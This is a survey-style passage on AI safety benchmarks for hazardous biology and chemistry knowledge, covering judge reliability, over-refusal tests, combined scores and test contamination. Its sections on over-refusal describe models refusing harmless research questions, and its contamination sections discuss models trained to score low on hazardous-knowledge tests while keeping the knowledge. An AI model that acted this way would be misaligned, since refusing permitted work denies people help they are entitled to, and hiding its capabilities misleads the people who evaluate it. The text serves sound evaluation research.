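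For ROK-FORTRESS, Lee and colleagues first had two people label 1,489 criteria, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.874. The best judge panel overall reached 0.736 against the human labels. Lee and colleagues picked it from 2,024 possible panels using those same labels, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. The panel that did best on the original English prompts had an F1 of 0.882 on those prompts, but only 0.754 on the prompts adapted to Korean language and settings.

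### Two ratings instead of one

Writing a rubric for each prompt takes a lot of expert time. SciHazard instead has a judge write a ten-item checklist for each question with the help of web searches. The checklist is meant to measure executability (E) and net-new risk (N) separately. Executability is how complete and workable the reply is, from 1 (critical steps are almost entirely missing) to 4 (someone could realistically carry it out). Net-new risk is how much the reply adds to what people can easily find, from 1 (common knowledge) to 4 (information that is extremely hard to get).

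To rate executability, the judge compares the reply with the checklist, and a reply that lacks an essential item can get only a low rating. To rate net-new risk, the judge picks out up to ten technical claims from the reply and searches the web to see how easily someone could find and combine them. Fixed rules turn these results into ratings, which the judge can change by at most one level in a final review.

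Li and colleagues tested the idea of separate ratings on people first. Three doctoral candidates in the relevant subjects each rated replies to 173 high-risk queries. They gave the two ratings and also one overall harm rating from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well they agreed. It is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The results were:

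| Rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Overall harm | 0.568 |
| Executability | 0.811 |
| Net-new risk | 0.768 |
| Composite of the two ratings | 0.832 |

When rating overall harm, the annotators disagreed about 43% as much as they would by chance, compared with only 17% for the composite. Li and colleagues explain that experts who give one overall rating weigh the two aspects differently. One may give a high rating to a workable recipe for something minor, while another reserves high ratings for rare knowledge.

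The composite uses this formula:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the question's severity level, from 1 to 5. R is 1 if the model answered and 0 if it refused. Dividing by 8, the highest possible sum of E and N, gives a fraction no greater than 1. If a question has severity 4 and the reply gets 3 for executability (E) and 2 for net-new risk (N), the score is 4 × 1 × 5/8, or 2.5. A refusal scores 0, and the worst possible reply to the most severe question scores 5.

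Because E and N are added, complete instructions that anyone can find (E = 4, N = 1) score the same as rare knowledge with nearly all the critical steps missing (E = 1, N = 4). Using this sum means judging the two equally harmful, and the agreement study can't show whether that judgement is right.

Severity also inflates the composite's alpha, because all three annotators' scores use the same H for a given question. No answer to a level 1 question can score above 1, and no answer to a level 5 question can score below 1.25, so even annotators who rated at random would agree to some extent. It is fairer to compare the alpha for overall harm, 0.568, with those for the two separate ratings, 0.811 and 0.768, which is still a large improvement.

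Refusals also complicate the averages. The model o3 refused 82.2% of SciHazard's hazardous questions and averaged 0.597 across all of them, while GPT-5.4 refused 18.8% and averaged 1.440. On answered questions alone, o3 averaged 3.372 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.783. Li and colleagues conclude that a high refusal rate can hide very harmful answers. Their warning is fair, but the two models answered different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

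### What the 90% improvement means

Li and colleagues report that their automatic score improves agreement with experts by 90.17% over the strongest alternative. This is a relative increase in a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily than small ones, not the percentage of cases in which the score agrees with experts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, kappa was 0.407 for an earlier method called DeepReject and 0.774 for SciHazard's method. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the figures were 0.436 and 0.754, an improvement of 73%. The 73% figure is more relevant because the benchmark's main results use Qwen as the judge.

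The comparison also favours SciHazard because the experts' composite comes from SciHazard's own formula. The other methods define harm differently, so they lose marks for not matching a definition they weren't designed to follow. A cleaner test compares SciHazard's steps with asking the same judge for each rating directly. With Gemini as the judge, the steps raised agreement with the experts from 0.548 to 0.764 for executability and from 0.397 to 0.722 for net-new risk. Dividing the work into steps clearly helps, though by less than 90%.

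Li and colleagues also tested whether the judge's scores depend on substance. They changed key values in replies to 200 harmful queries so that the instructions would no longer work, and SciHazard's average score fell by 27%, as it should. Adding safety warnings without changing the content lowered the score by only 4%, compared with 54% for StrongReject, an older rubric.

### Bias, blind spots and judges that refuse

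A model judge can rank replies sensibly and still give unreliable scores. Jin and colleagues had three experts grade 50 of the replies that GPT-4o-mini had graded for harm in FUSE. The judge and the experts ranked the replies fairly similarly (rank correlation 0.63), but the judge's scores were 18.4 points higher on average, which overstated harm. The judge's scores were also 23.8 points too high on 50 conversations graded for how well the model resisted, which overstated safety. Jin and colleagues sensibly use these scores only to compare models.

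Even comparisons between models can be skewed if the judge scores some developers' models differently. On harm, GPT-4o-mini scored replies from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of five other judges, but replies from other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points above it. A judge that overrates answers from its own model family makes those models look more dangerous, because a more complete answer counts as more harmful. The 12 models' average harm scores fall within 8.6 points of each other, so a bias of this size could easily change their order.

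A panel reduces this problem only if its members make different mistakes. If a model and all its judges wrongly treat baking soda and baking powder as interchangeable, the judges will approve a recipe that doesn't work. In a harm test, the same kind of error would make useless instructions look dangerous. A judge could also miss a detail that only a specialist would recognise as important. All three of FORTRESS's judges are among the 26 models it tests, and SciHazard's main judge grades its own replies. Having people grade a sample of replies from every model family would help expose such errors.

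Judge models may refuse to grade some answers because of their own safeguards. Lee and colleagues tried 24 judge configurations for ROK-FORTRESS. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 of any single judge, 0.824, but it graded only 77.4% of the items and refused the rest. The judge o4-mini graded every item and scored 0.823. The refused items probably include some of the most harmful replies. Leaving them out could make a model look safer than it is, and counting them as harmless certainly would, so builders should publish the share of items that each judge graded.

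## Testing whether models refuse harmless questions

If a safeguard test contains only harmful requests, a program that refuses every request gets the best possible score. On SoSBench, its rate of policy-violating replies would be 0%. But it would also refuse to explain how to kill a Python thread, which means stopping one part of a running program. Knight and colleagues give this as an example of a harmless request that models may refuse because it sounds violent.

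In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models, one of which was how strictly a model refuses. To find out whether a strict model can also tell harmful requests from harmless ones, a builder has to include both kinds and report the results for each.

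### Harmless partners for harmful prompts

In FORTRESS, the expert who wrote each harmful prompt also wrote its benign counterpart, which asks for something like historical or educational information. One counterpart, for example, asks for an account of a famous robbery in Boston in 1950. The over-refusal score is the percentage of the 500 counterparts that a model refuses. These were some of the results in 2025:

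| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 | 109 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6 | 3 |

Among these four models, those with lower risk scores refused more harmless prompts, but the increase in refusals was not proportional to the drop in risk. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 scored 45 points lower on risk and refused 19 more harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 8 points lower than o1 but refused 83 more.

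Newer models have since replaced all four. On the current FORTRESS leaderboard, which also uses private prompts, Knight and colleagues give risk scores of 13.43 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 14.24 for Gemini 4 Neon and 15.60 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has a score of 12.96. Judged by risk alone, it looks as good as the newest models, even though it refused 21% of the harmless prompts. The leaderboard gives over-refusal scores only for older models, so readers can't tell whether the new ones achieve their low risk while refusing fewer harmless prompts.

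One of the leaderboard's scoring rules also partly defeats the purpose of the harmless counterparts. Some companies use filters that block a prompt before the model can respond. The leaderboard gives a blocked harmful prompt a risk score of 0 but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A service that blocked every prompt would therefore get the best possible result, 0 for both risk and over-refusal. The user gets no answer in either case, so it would make more sense to count blocked prompts in both scores.

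The harmless counterparts are also fairly easy. Of the 26 models with over-refusal scores on the leaderboard, 22 refused fewer than 6% of them. The harmful prompts contain tricks meant to get past safeguards, so a model may be able to tell the two kinds apart by style.

Li and colleagues made this test harder in SciHazard with 600 harmless questions. Each reuses the high-risk words of a hazardous question but asks about defence, detection or emergency response. A question in this style might ask what a parent should do if a child swallows a poisonous cleaning product. A model that reacts only to words like "poisonous" would refuse it.

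This design relies on a question's apparent purpose, which can be misleading. For example, someone who wants to avoid detection also has a reason to ask how detection works. Li and colleagues treat a question as harmless if its purpose complies with the usage policies of the main AI companies. This rule is workable, but it lets the companies whose models are being tested partly decide which questions count as harmless.

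Another way to build matched prompts is to keep the task the same and change only its subject. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) contains 47 groups of three prompts about protein design. In each group, one prompt concerns an ordinary human protein, another a protein from a serious pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from a strictly controlled organism. The three kinds of prompt have similar lengths, and no technical term appears in only one kind, so differences in refusals should mostly reflect the subject. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models.

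### BioTIER's three tiers

All these designs have to sort requests into those a model should answer and those it should refuse, but some requests are suitable for one user and not for another. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built BioTIER to allow for this. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide its 542 prompts into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
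|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The Related Biology tier covers 24 themes. Ten are deliberately close to the boundary, with harmless questions about subjects such as virology and biosafety, and the rest cover biology that poses no direct security risk.

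Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. For each model, they report the share of prompts it refused in the first two tiers combined and the share it answered in the third. They count a block by a company's filter as a refusal in both measures, which avoids the problem with the FORTRESS leaderboard.

| Model | Refused, first two tiers | Answered, Related Biology |
|---|---|---|
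| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95% to 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | At least 98% |

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Over-refusal occurred mostly in Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models, and most of those still answered over 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 64 more of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers than Grok 4.20 did, and about 30 more of the 144 harmless prompts.

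One score can rise without the other falling. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the first two tiers rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between two runs of the test, while the share of harmless prompts it answered hardly changed. But BioTIER has only 144 harmless prompts, so it can't measure small changes in over-refusal precisely. The margin of error on a score like Claude Sonnet 4.6's is up to 7 points.

The refusals also weren't spread evenly across topics. One theme in the top tier, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. A model can therefore refuse too much near the boundary in one area and too little in another, and an overall score would not show this.

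BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its other prompts. This is a weakness because a model that refused long, practical requests and answered short, conceptual ones would score well without assessing the risk. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions too, which may partly explain their low scores on the harmless prompts.

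### Routine research and ambiguous chemistry

Models refuse far more harmless work when the requests look like real research tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps using files and software tools. It used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard, for example in an attached data file. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

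Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. The wording of the tasks exaggerates the problem, because the routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen", while the writers of the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning signs. More tellingly, combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more of the routine ones (correlation 0.91), so they seem to differ mainly in strictness.

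Most of these refusals came from companies' filters, before the model could examine the task. The filter on GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues found some evidence that models catch more hidden hazards when they can examine the files first, but it is weak because the filters stopped so many runs.

Scale AI's DualChem consists of 600 chemistry questions, all of which could support either legitimate research or harmful activity (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Scale AI developed the set with input from US government experts and tested more than 30 models on it.

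The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Help from a model raised the accuracy of people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry from about 32% to about 48%. Models often recognised that a question was potentially dual-use but still gave a substantive answer in most cases. Their ratings of how serious a question was matched the experts' only weakly.

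Sehwag presents models' willingness to answer as a possible weakness in safeguards, but the questions are ambiguous by design, and being dual-use isn't enough reason to refuse one. Chemistry teachers, for example, teach some lessons they know could be misused. The poor severity ratings are more worrying, because a model that can't tell mild questions from serious ones can't refuse only the serious ones.

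### Combining refusals and answers in one score

A company choosing a model may want a single score that combines refusals and answers. Such a score is easier to defend than an average of capability and safeguard scores, because both of its parts measure whether the model chooses to answer. The ranking still depends on the weight given to each part.

Artificial Analysis combines the two in its Safety Index, which draws on five evaluations, including its own version of FORTRESS. It uses a refusal-weighted mean, which counts the refusal of harmful requests more heavily than the answering of harmless ones because of how serious the harms are. The simplest mean of this kind is:

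S = wR + (1 − w)C

R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, C is the percentage of harmless requests that it answers, and w is the weight on R. R and C count equally when w is 0.5, and R counts more when w is higher.

Two current models show how much the weight can matter. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), in early November Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the prompts in BioTIER's first two tiers and answered 56.7% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.7 refused about 80% and answered between 97% and 99%. Taking 98% for Grok 4.7, the formula gives these scores:

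| Weight on refusals (w) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.9 | 89.0 |
| 0.6 | 82.1 | 87.2 |
| 0.7 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| 0.8 | 90.5 | 83.6 |

Grok 4.7 scores higher at the two lower weights and Claude Opus 5.5 at the two higher ones. Claude Opus 5.5 is 19 points ahead on refusals and 41.3 points behind on answers, so the two models tie when 19w = 41.3(1 − w), where w is the weight on refusals, or w ≈ 0.68. At that weight, one point of refusals is worth about 2.2 points of answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher if a point of refusals is worth more than that.

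A high weight on refusing harmful requests can also reward models for refusing everything, which the harmless questions were meant to prevent. With w at 0.7, a program that refuses everything scores 70, while a model that refuses half of the harmful requests and answers all the harmless ones scores 65.

A weighted harmonic mean avoids this:

S = 1 / (w/R + (1 − w)/C)

This score falls towards zero if either R or C does, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. It also penalises gaps between R and C more heavily. With w still at 0.7, Grok 4.7 scores 84.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 80.9, which reverses their order in the table. A builder who publishes a combined score should therefore state the type of mean and the weight, and report R and C separately.

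Weidener and colleagues combine the two rates with Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything or answers everything gets 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 19 models, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Using J still involves a choice of weights, because with the rates written as fractions it equals R + C − 1 and so ranks models exactly as the simple mean does with a weight of 0.5.

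None of these formulas accounts for how often people make each kind of request. Suppose a model receives 10,000 biology requests, and 10 of them are harmful. At the rates above, Claude Opus 5.5 would refuse about 2 more of the harmful requests than Grok 4.7 would, and about 4,100 more of the harmless ones. The 4,100 figure is probably much too high for ordinary use, because BioTIER includes so many harmless questions close to the boundary. The right weight still depends on what might happen if Grok 4.7 answered those 2 extra harmful requests, which a benchmark can't measure.

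### Who decides that a request is harmless

The tests differ in how requests are judged harmless. In FORTRESS, the expert who wrote the prompt decides, and in BioTIER, experts decide by consensus. Weidener and colleagues use public databases and official control lists. Wintermute and colleagues take their routine tasks from published research, but they don't assume that every refusal is a mistake.

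These authorities can disagree about very similar requests. One dual-use prompt in RefusalBench asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin on a US control list, and refusing it raises a model's J. BioSecBench-Refusal classes a similar request about a snake toxin as routine because it resembles antivenom research, and counts a refusal as a refusal of legitimate work. The bacterial toxin's presence on the control list explains some of the difference, but a scientist working on an antidote to it would have just as good a reason to ask.

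From a security point of view, a dangerous answer is a much worse mistake than a needless refusal, because a single dangerous answer could contribute to a catastrophe, while a student who is refused needlessly loses some time. Checking who the user is helps only partly. Marshall and colleagues point out that people can share their login details and that intentions are harder to verify than identity. They would keep restrictions on the most strictly controlled pathogens and toxins even for verified researchers.

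People who put more weight on access to research reply that needless refusals do more than waste a little time. Weidener and colleagues, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, note that when a model runs an automated research project, a refusal at any step stops the whole project. Wintermute and colleagues add that when a model refuses tasks taken from published papers, it is stricter than the journals that published them.

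BioTIER's middle tier depends on a system for verifying researchers, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically introduced one for AI biosecurity. They tested the models as members of the public would use them and counted refusals in the middle tier as correct. The results therefore don't show whether any model would help a verified researcher. Without a verification system, a model with a perfect score would refuse 149 prompts even when they came from scientists who should get an answer.

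Both sides can also cite the finding that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers. Supporters of access can argue that strict models mainly inconvenience honest users, since an attacker can switch to another model. SecureBio agrees that strict models offer little security if capable, permissive ones are freely available. But Marshall and colleagues conclude that all developers should adopt a common minimum standard. Their argument is strongest for the top tier, where few researchers need the answers, and weaker for the middle one.

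A builder can't settle this dispute, but can show how much the scores depend on where the experts drew the line by reporting borderline questions separately from plainly harmless biology. Most of the harmless prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused were borderline, so moving them to another tier would raise its score without any change in its behaviour. Wintermute and colleagues label each task with its biosafety level and type of risk, which similarly lets the operators of a public chatbot and a restricted research platform apply different standards.

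## Keeping the questions out of training data

All the scores discussed so far rest on the assumption that a model is seeing the questions for the first time. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in training data, breaks this assumption. It can be accidental or deliberate, and it can raise or lower a score.

### How questions get into training data

Developers collect much of their training text automatically from the web. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, lists three ways test questions can get into training data: web pages that quote them, public datasets that include test sets, and synthetic text that models write based on test problems. Researchers put more test questions on the web whenever they print samples in a paper or upload a test file with their code.

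A test set is tiny compared with a model's training data, so a few copies of one file can expose every question, even if contaminated documents are a very small share of the data. In the *K2-Horizon* training data, they made up at most 0.026% of any part. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of a logic test word for word in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had reported results on that test. The developers have since fixed the error.

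Testing a commercial model can also leak questions, because the researcher has to send them to the company's servers, and the company could keep them for training. For *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), researchers generally sent OpenAI their problems through its API, since the company trained on conversations from its chat website but not on API requests.

A model with web access may also find the answers during the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count this as contamination even though nothing enters the training data. Only the people running the test can prevent it, so the test set's builder can't promise that every future score will be free of contamination.

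Angulo and colleagues argue that overlap with training data is a problem only if it lets a model score well without the ability that the test is meant to measure. WMDP measures knowledge, so a high score is valid if the model learned biology from published papers, but not if it memorised the questions and the letters of the correct answers.

### Capability scores that are too high

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of contamination in a controlled experiment. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four options, and the right one depended on an invented fact that a model couldn't work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. The versions that hadn't seen a fact scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Those that had seen it scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher,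 even though each fact appeared 64 times in training. The effect varied with the model and the type of task, so these figures can't be used to correct contaminated scores in general.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four public base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model's text matched the whole question and its official answer, ignoring spacing and capitalization.

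ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the highest average score of the four across 20 tests, at 85.2. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. These are ERNIE's results on three of the tests, with a last column calculated from the published figures:

| Test | Questions leaked | Score | Score with no credit for leaked questions | Score on the other questions |
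|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | About 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86% |

Giving no credit for the leaked questions assumes that ERNIE would have failed all of them if it hadn't seen them before. The last column makes this doubtful, because ERNIE did almost as well on the other questions. It may have been able to answer most of the leaked questions anyway, or it may have seen the others too and not written them out. Neither its first-place nor its last-place ranking is therefore reliable.

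Contamination can raise scores even on questions that never leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, which are test questions restated in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When duplicates made up a more realistic 4 in every 10,000 training items, several models still gained 10 to 11 points on the unseen half.

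Scores on a related test didn't improve, so Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly become better at this particular test. The related test is weaker evidence, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it.

This is probably less of a problem for a test of facts, since learning one fact about yeast doesn't reveal another. But a model can still learn the question writers' habits. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that learned to do this from the public questions could also do it on private questions by the same writers.

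### Safeguard scores that are too high

A model trained on the prompts of a safeguard test may learn to refuse those prompts but still answer similar questions that were not in the test.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that one safety filter classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones, so contamination may explain only part of the gap.

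The same doubt applies to *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), which rewrote the prompts of AIR-Bench 2024. The average score of 14 models fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a model refused everything. Kimi K2's score fell by 0.19 and DeepSeek V3.2's by 0.20. These models may have learned to refuse the old prompts, but the new prompts were also meant to be more challenging.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard test from the industry association MLCommons. The test's rules bar developers from studying the tested topics and tuning a model to refuse questions about them, and developers who break the rules may be permanently banned. MLCommons also keeps the details of its model judges secret so that nobody can use them as a filter to get a perfect score. The rules rely partly on developers' own declarations, so they probably deter careless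 developers more than dishonest ones.

### Low scores that hide knowledge

A developer may want a low score on a test of hazardous knowledge because it makes the model look safer. Training the model to fail a public set of questions could lower the score without removing the wider knowledge. None of the studies below claims that a company has done this, but research on unlearning shows that a model can score low on such a test and still have the knowledge.

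*EvoMU* (2026) used WMDP's biology questions as the material to unlearn, then measured success by the drop in accuracy on the same questions. That result can't show whether the model lost any knowledge beyond those questions.

Other researchers use a separate collection of texts that accompanies WMDP. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long word from each correct answer appeared anywhere in those texts. It found matches for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. The check is crude, because an answer made up of numbers or short words could never match. Still, it suggests that removing only what the texts contain should leave many of the cybersecurity answers intact, so a large fall in the cybersecurity score would need another explanation.

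One possible explanation is that the model has learned to fail whenever it sees certain words. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) tested this on the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. The researchers took harmless general-knowledge questions and replaced one wrong option in each with the name of a virus that appears often in the unlearning texts. The change shouldn't affect a model that knows the right answer, but the unlearned model's accuracy fell by 28%.

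Suppressed knowledge can also return. O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained on filtered data with models that had learned the material and were then trained to suppress it. After further training on unrelated text, the suppression quickly wore off, while the models trained on filtered data still scored low. Two models can therefore have similar WMDP scores even though one still contains the knowledge and the other never learned it.

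Changing the form of the questions would help expose a misleadingly low score, but most studies of this kind of unlearning have relied on multiple-choice questions rather than open answers, according to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025). Private questions also help, such as the 122 sensitive biology questions that Li and colleagues used as a check.

### Precautions and their limits

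The most common precaution is a held-out set of unpublished questions. Knight and colleagues published 500 of the 1,010 harmful prompts in FORTRESS. Of AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, only a tenth of the practice prompts are public. Gray Swan, an AI security company that publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, keeps all the questions in the tracker's own benchmarks private.

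A held-out set stays private only if everyone who handles it is careful. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that builders must trust model providers not to change their data policies and every researcher with access not to make a mistake. The rules for *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test, forbid running the private questions on a service that can't adequately guarantee it won't keep or misuse them. This rule is sensible, but the builder still has to trust the provider's guarantee.

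Builders can also put a canary, a string of characters that appears nowhere else, in their files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. If a model later reproduces the string, it has probably trained on a file that contained it.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, has the same 28-character marker in its public files and on every private question. If a model reproduces the marker and its developers never had access to the public files, this is meant to show that the private questions leaked. Few developers could prove they never had access, because anyone collecting text from the web may have picked up the public files.

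Markers also don't work if a developer ignores them, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) warns. A question usually loses its marker when someone copies it into a blog post.

Encryption keeps questions away from programs that collect web text, even if the builder publishes the password next to the file. Gated release makes people register or prove who they are before they get access. The WMDP biology texts used in unlearning, for example, are available only after registration. Both methods mainly prevent accidental training on the questions, since anyone who gets them can still post them elsewhere. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) goes further and proposes publishing test sets in a form that works for testing but that models can't learn from.

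Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from a leak. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to rotate into AILuminate's official set. But a model's score may change because the questions changed, so old and new results aren't directly comparable. AILuminate's rules therefore require developers to state the version they used and to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

The last option is to test only models whose training ended before the questions were published. This can help check the questions but not compare current models, nearly all of which finished training long after WMDP appeared in 2024.

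### Detecting contamination

Developers can search their own training data for test questions. *K2-Horizon* looked for any run of eight tokens that also appeared in a test question, measured how far the match extended, and gave rare phrases more weight than common ones. This method misses paraphrased or translated questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried standard filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5%.

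Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they have to look for signs in a model's behaviour that it was trained on the test questions. Statistical methods check, for example, whether the model predicts those questions unusually well. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models, mostly ones whose training data they could check. The methods were right in only 201 of 335 cases (60%). Some flagged ordinary differences between two sets of text as signs of training, and others needed far more text than a test set contains. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still the most reliable evidence.

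Another approach is to change the questions and see whether the score falls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops suggest that the models had adapted to the familiar tasks, although the altered ones may also be harder.

A model may have trained on the test questions even if its score doesn't fall when they are reworded. In Singh's experiment, models gained almost as much on reworded tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) as on the originals, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed the contamination.

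A builder with both public and private questions can compare scores on the two sets to check for contamination. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, cites an earlier study that made a private version of a public arithmetic test and found that some model families did up to 13% worse on it. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. On NitiBench+, 13 models' scores on the two sets differed by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most, so a much larger gap for a new model would be suspicious. *GIM* (2026), a general reasoning test, found a correlation of about 0.97 between public and private results across 47 model configurations, with no sign of contamination.

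Small sets make this check less sensitive. With 500 public and 510 private prompts, as in FORTRESS, the margin of error on the gap can be as much as 6 points, so the check could miss a smaller effect. Close agreement between the two scores can also mislead if training on the public questions raises both, as in the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues.

### Publishing or keeping the questions secret

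Publishing a test set lets outsiders find its faults. In WMDP, for example, outsiders found questions that models could guess from the options and others that weren't dual-use enough. *TRUCE* (2024) identifies two main problems with private tests. Questions that nobody else can see are hard to audit, and companies want to keep their models secret too, so usually either the company has to share its model or the builder has to share the questions.

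Gray Swan publishes its methods, an independence policy and a way to report errors. These help, but readers can't report a wrong answer key or an ambiguous prompt they have never seen. *GUIGuard-Bench* provides a record of the exact versions of the data, code, prompts and judge with each private result. An auditor with access could use this record to repeat the test, but everyone else still has to trust the builder.

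There is more reason than usual to keep hazardous-knowledge questions secret, because some are too sensitive to publish anyway. Still, publishing part of the set seems better than publishing all or none of it, as long as that part is safe to release. If the builder splits the questions at random, the faults outsiders find in the public part also indicate how common faults are in the private part. For example, if 5% of the public answers are wrong, the private error rate is probably similar. This doesn't hold if the builder keeps the most sensitive questions private, as Li and colleagues did, because the public questions are then not a random sample of the set.

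## Running dozens of models under the same conditions

Two researchers can ask the same model the same questions and get different scores, for example because only one let it search the web. A ranking of dozens of models depends on many such choices, and the field has only recently begun to agree on them. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), developers reported capability results in fairly standard ways but mostly did not do so for safety results. In 2026 NIST still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

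### What to fix and record

One condition is the system message, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Another is the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each word. Raising the temperature, the best-known of these settings, makes replies more varied. A third is the reasoning budget, which limits how much a model can write while working out its answer.

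| Condition | What to record | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and the company hosting it | Weidener and colleagues name the three routes through which they reached their 19 models |
| Date | Day of each run | Marshall and colleagues list run dates for each model |
| Prompt wording | Full template, including any worked examples | Li and colleagues used one template for every model |
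| System message | Full text, or a note that there was none | Weidener and colleagues gave every model the same two sentences |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar values | Weidener and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 |
| Reasoning budget | Setting or token limit | Marshall and colleagues used the highest public setting |
| Search access | Any tools the model could use | Marshall and colleagues allowed none |
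| Repeats | Number of replies per question | Ten for Marshall and colleagues, five for Weidener and colleagues |
| Test-set version | Version number or date | Marshall and colleagues used the March 2026 version of BioTIER |

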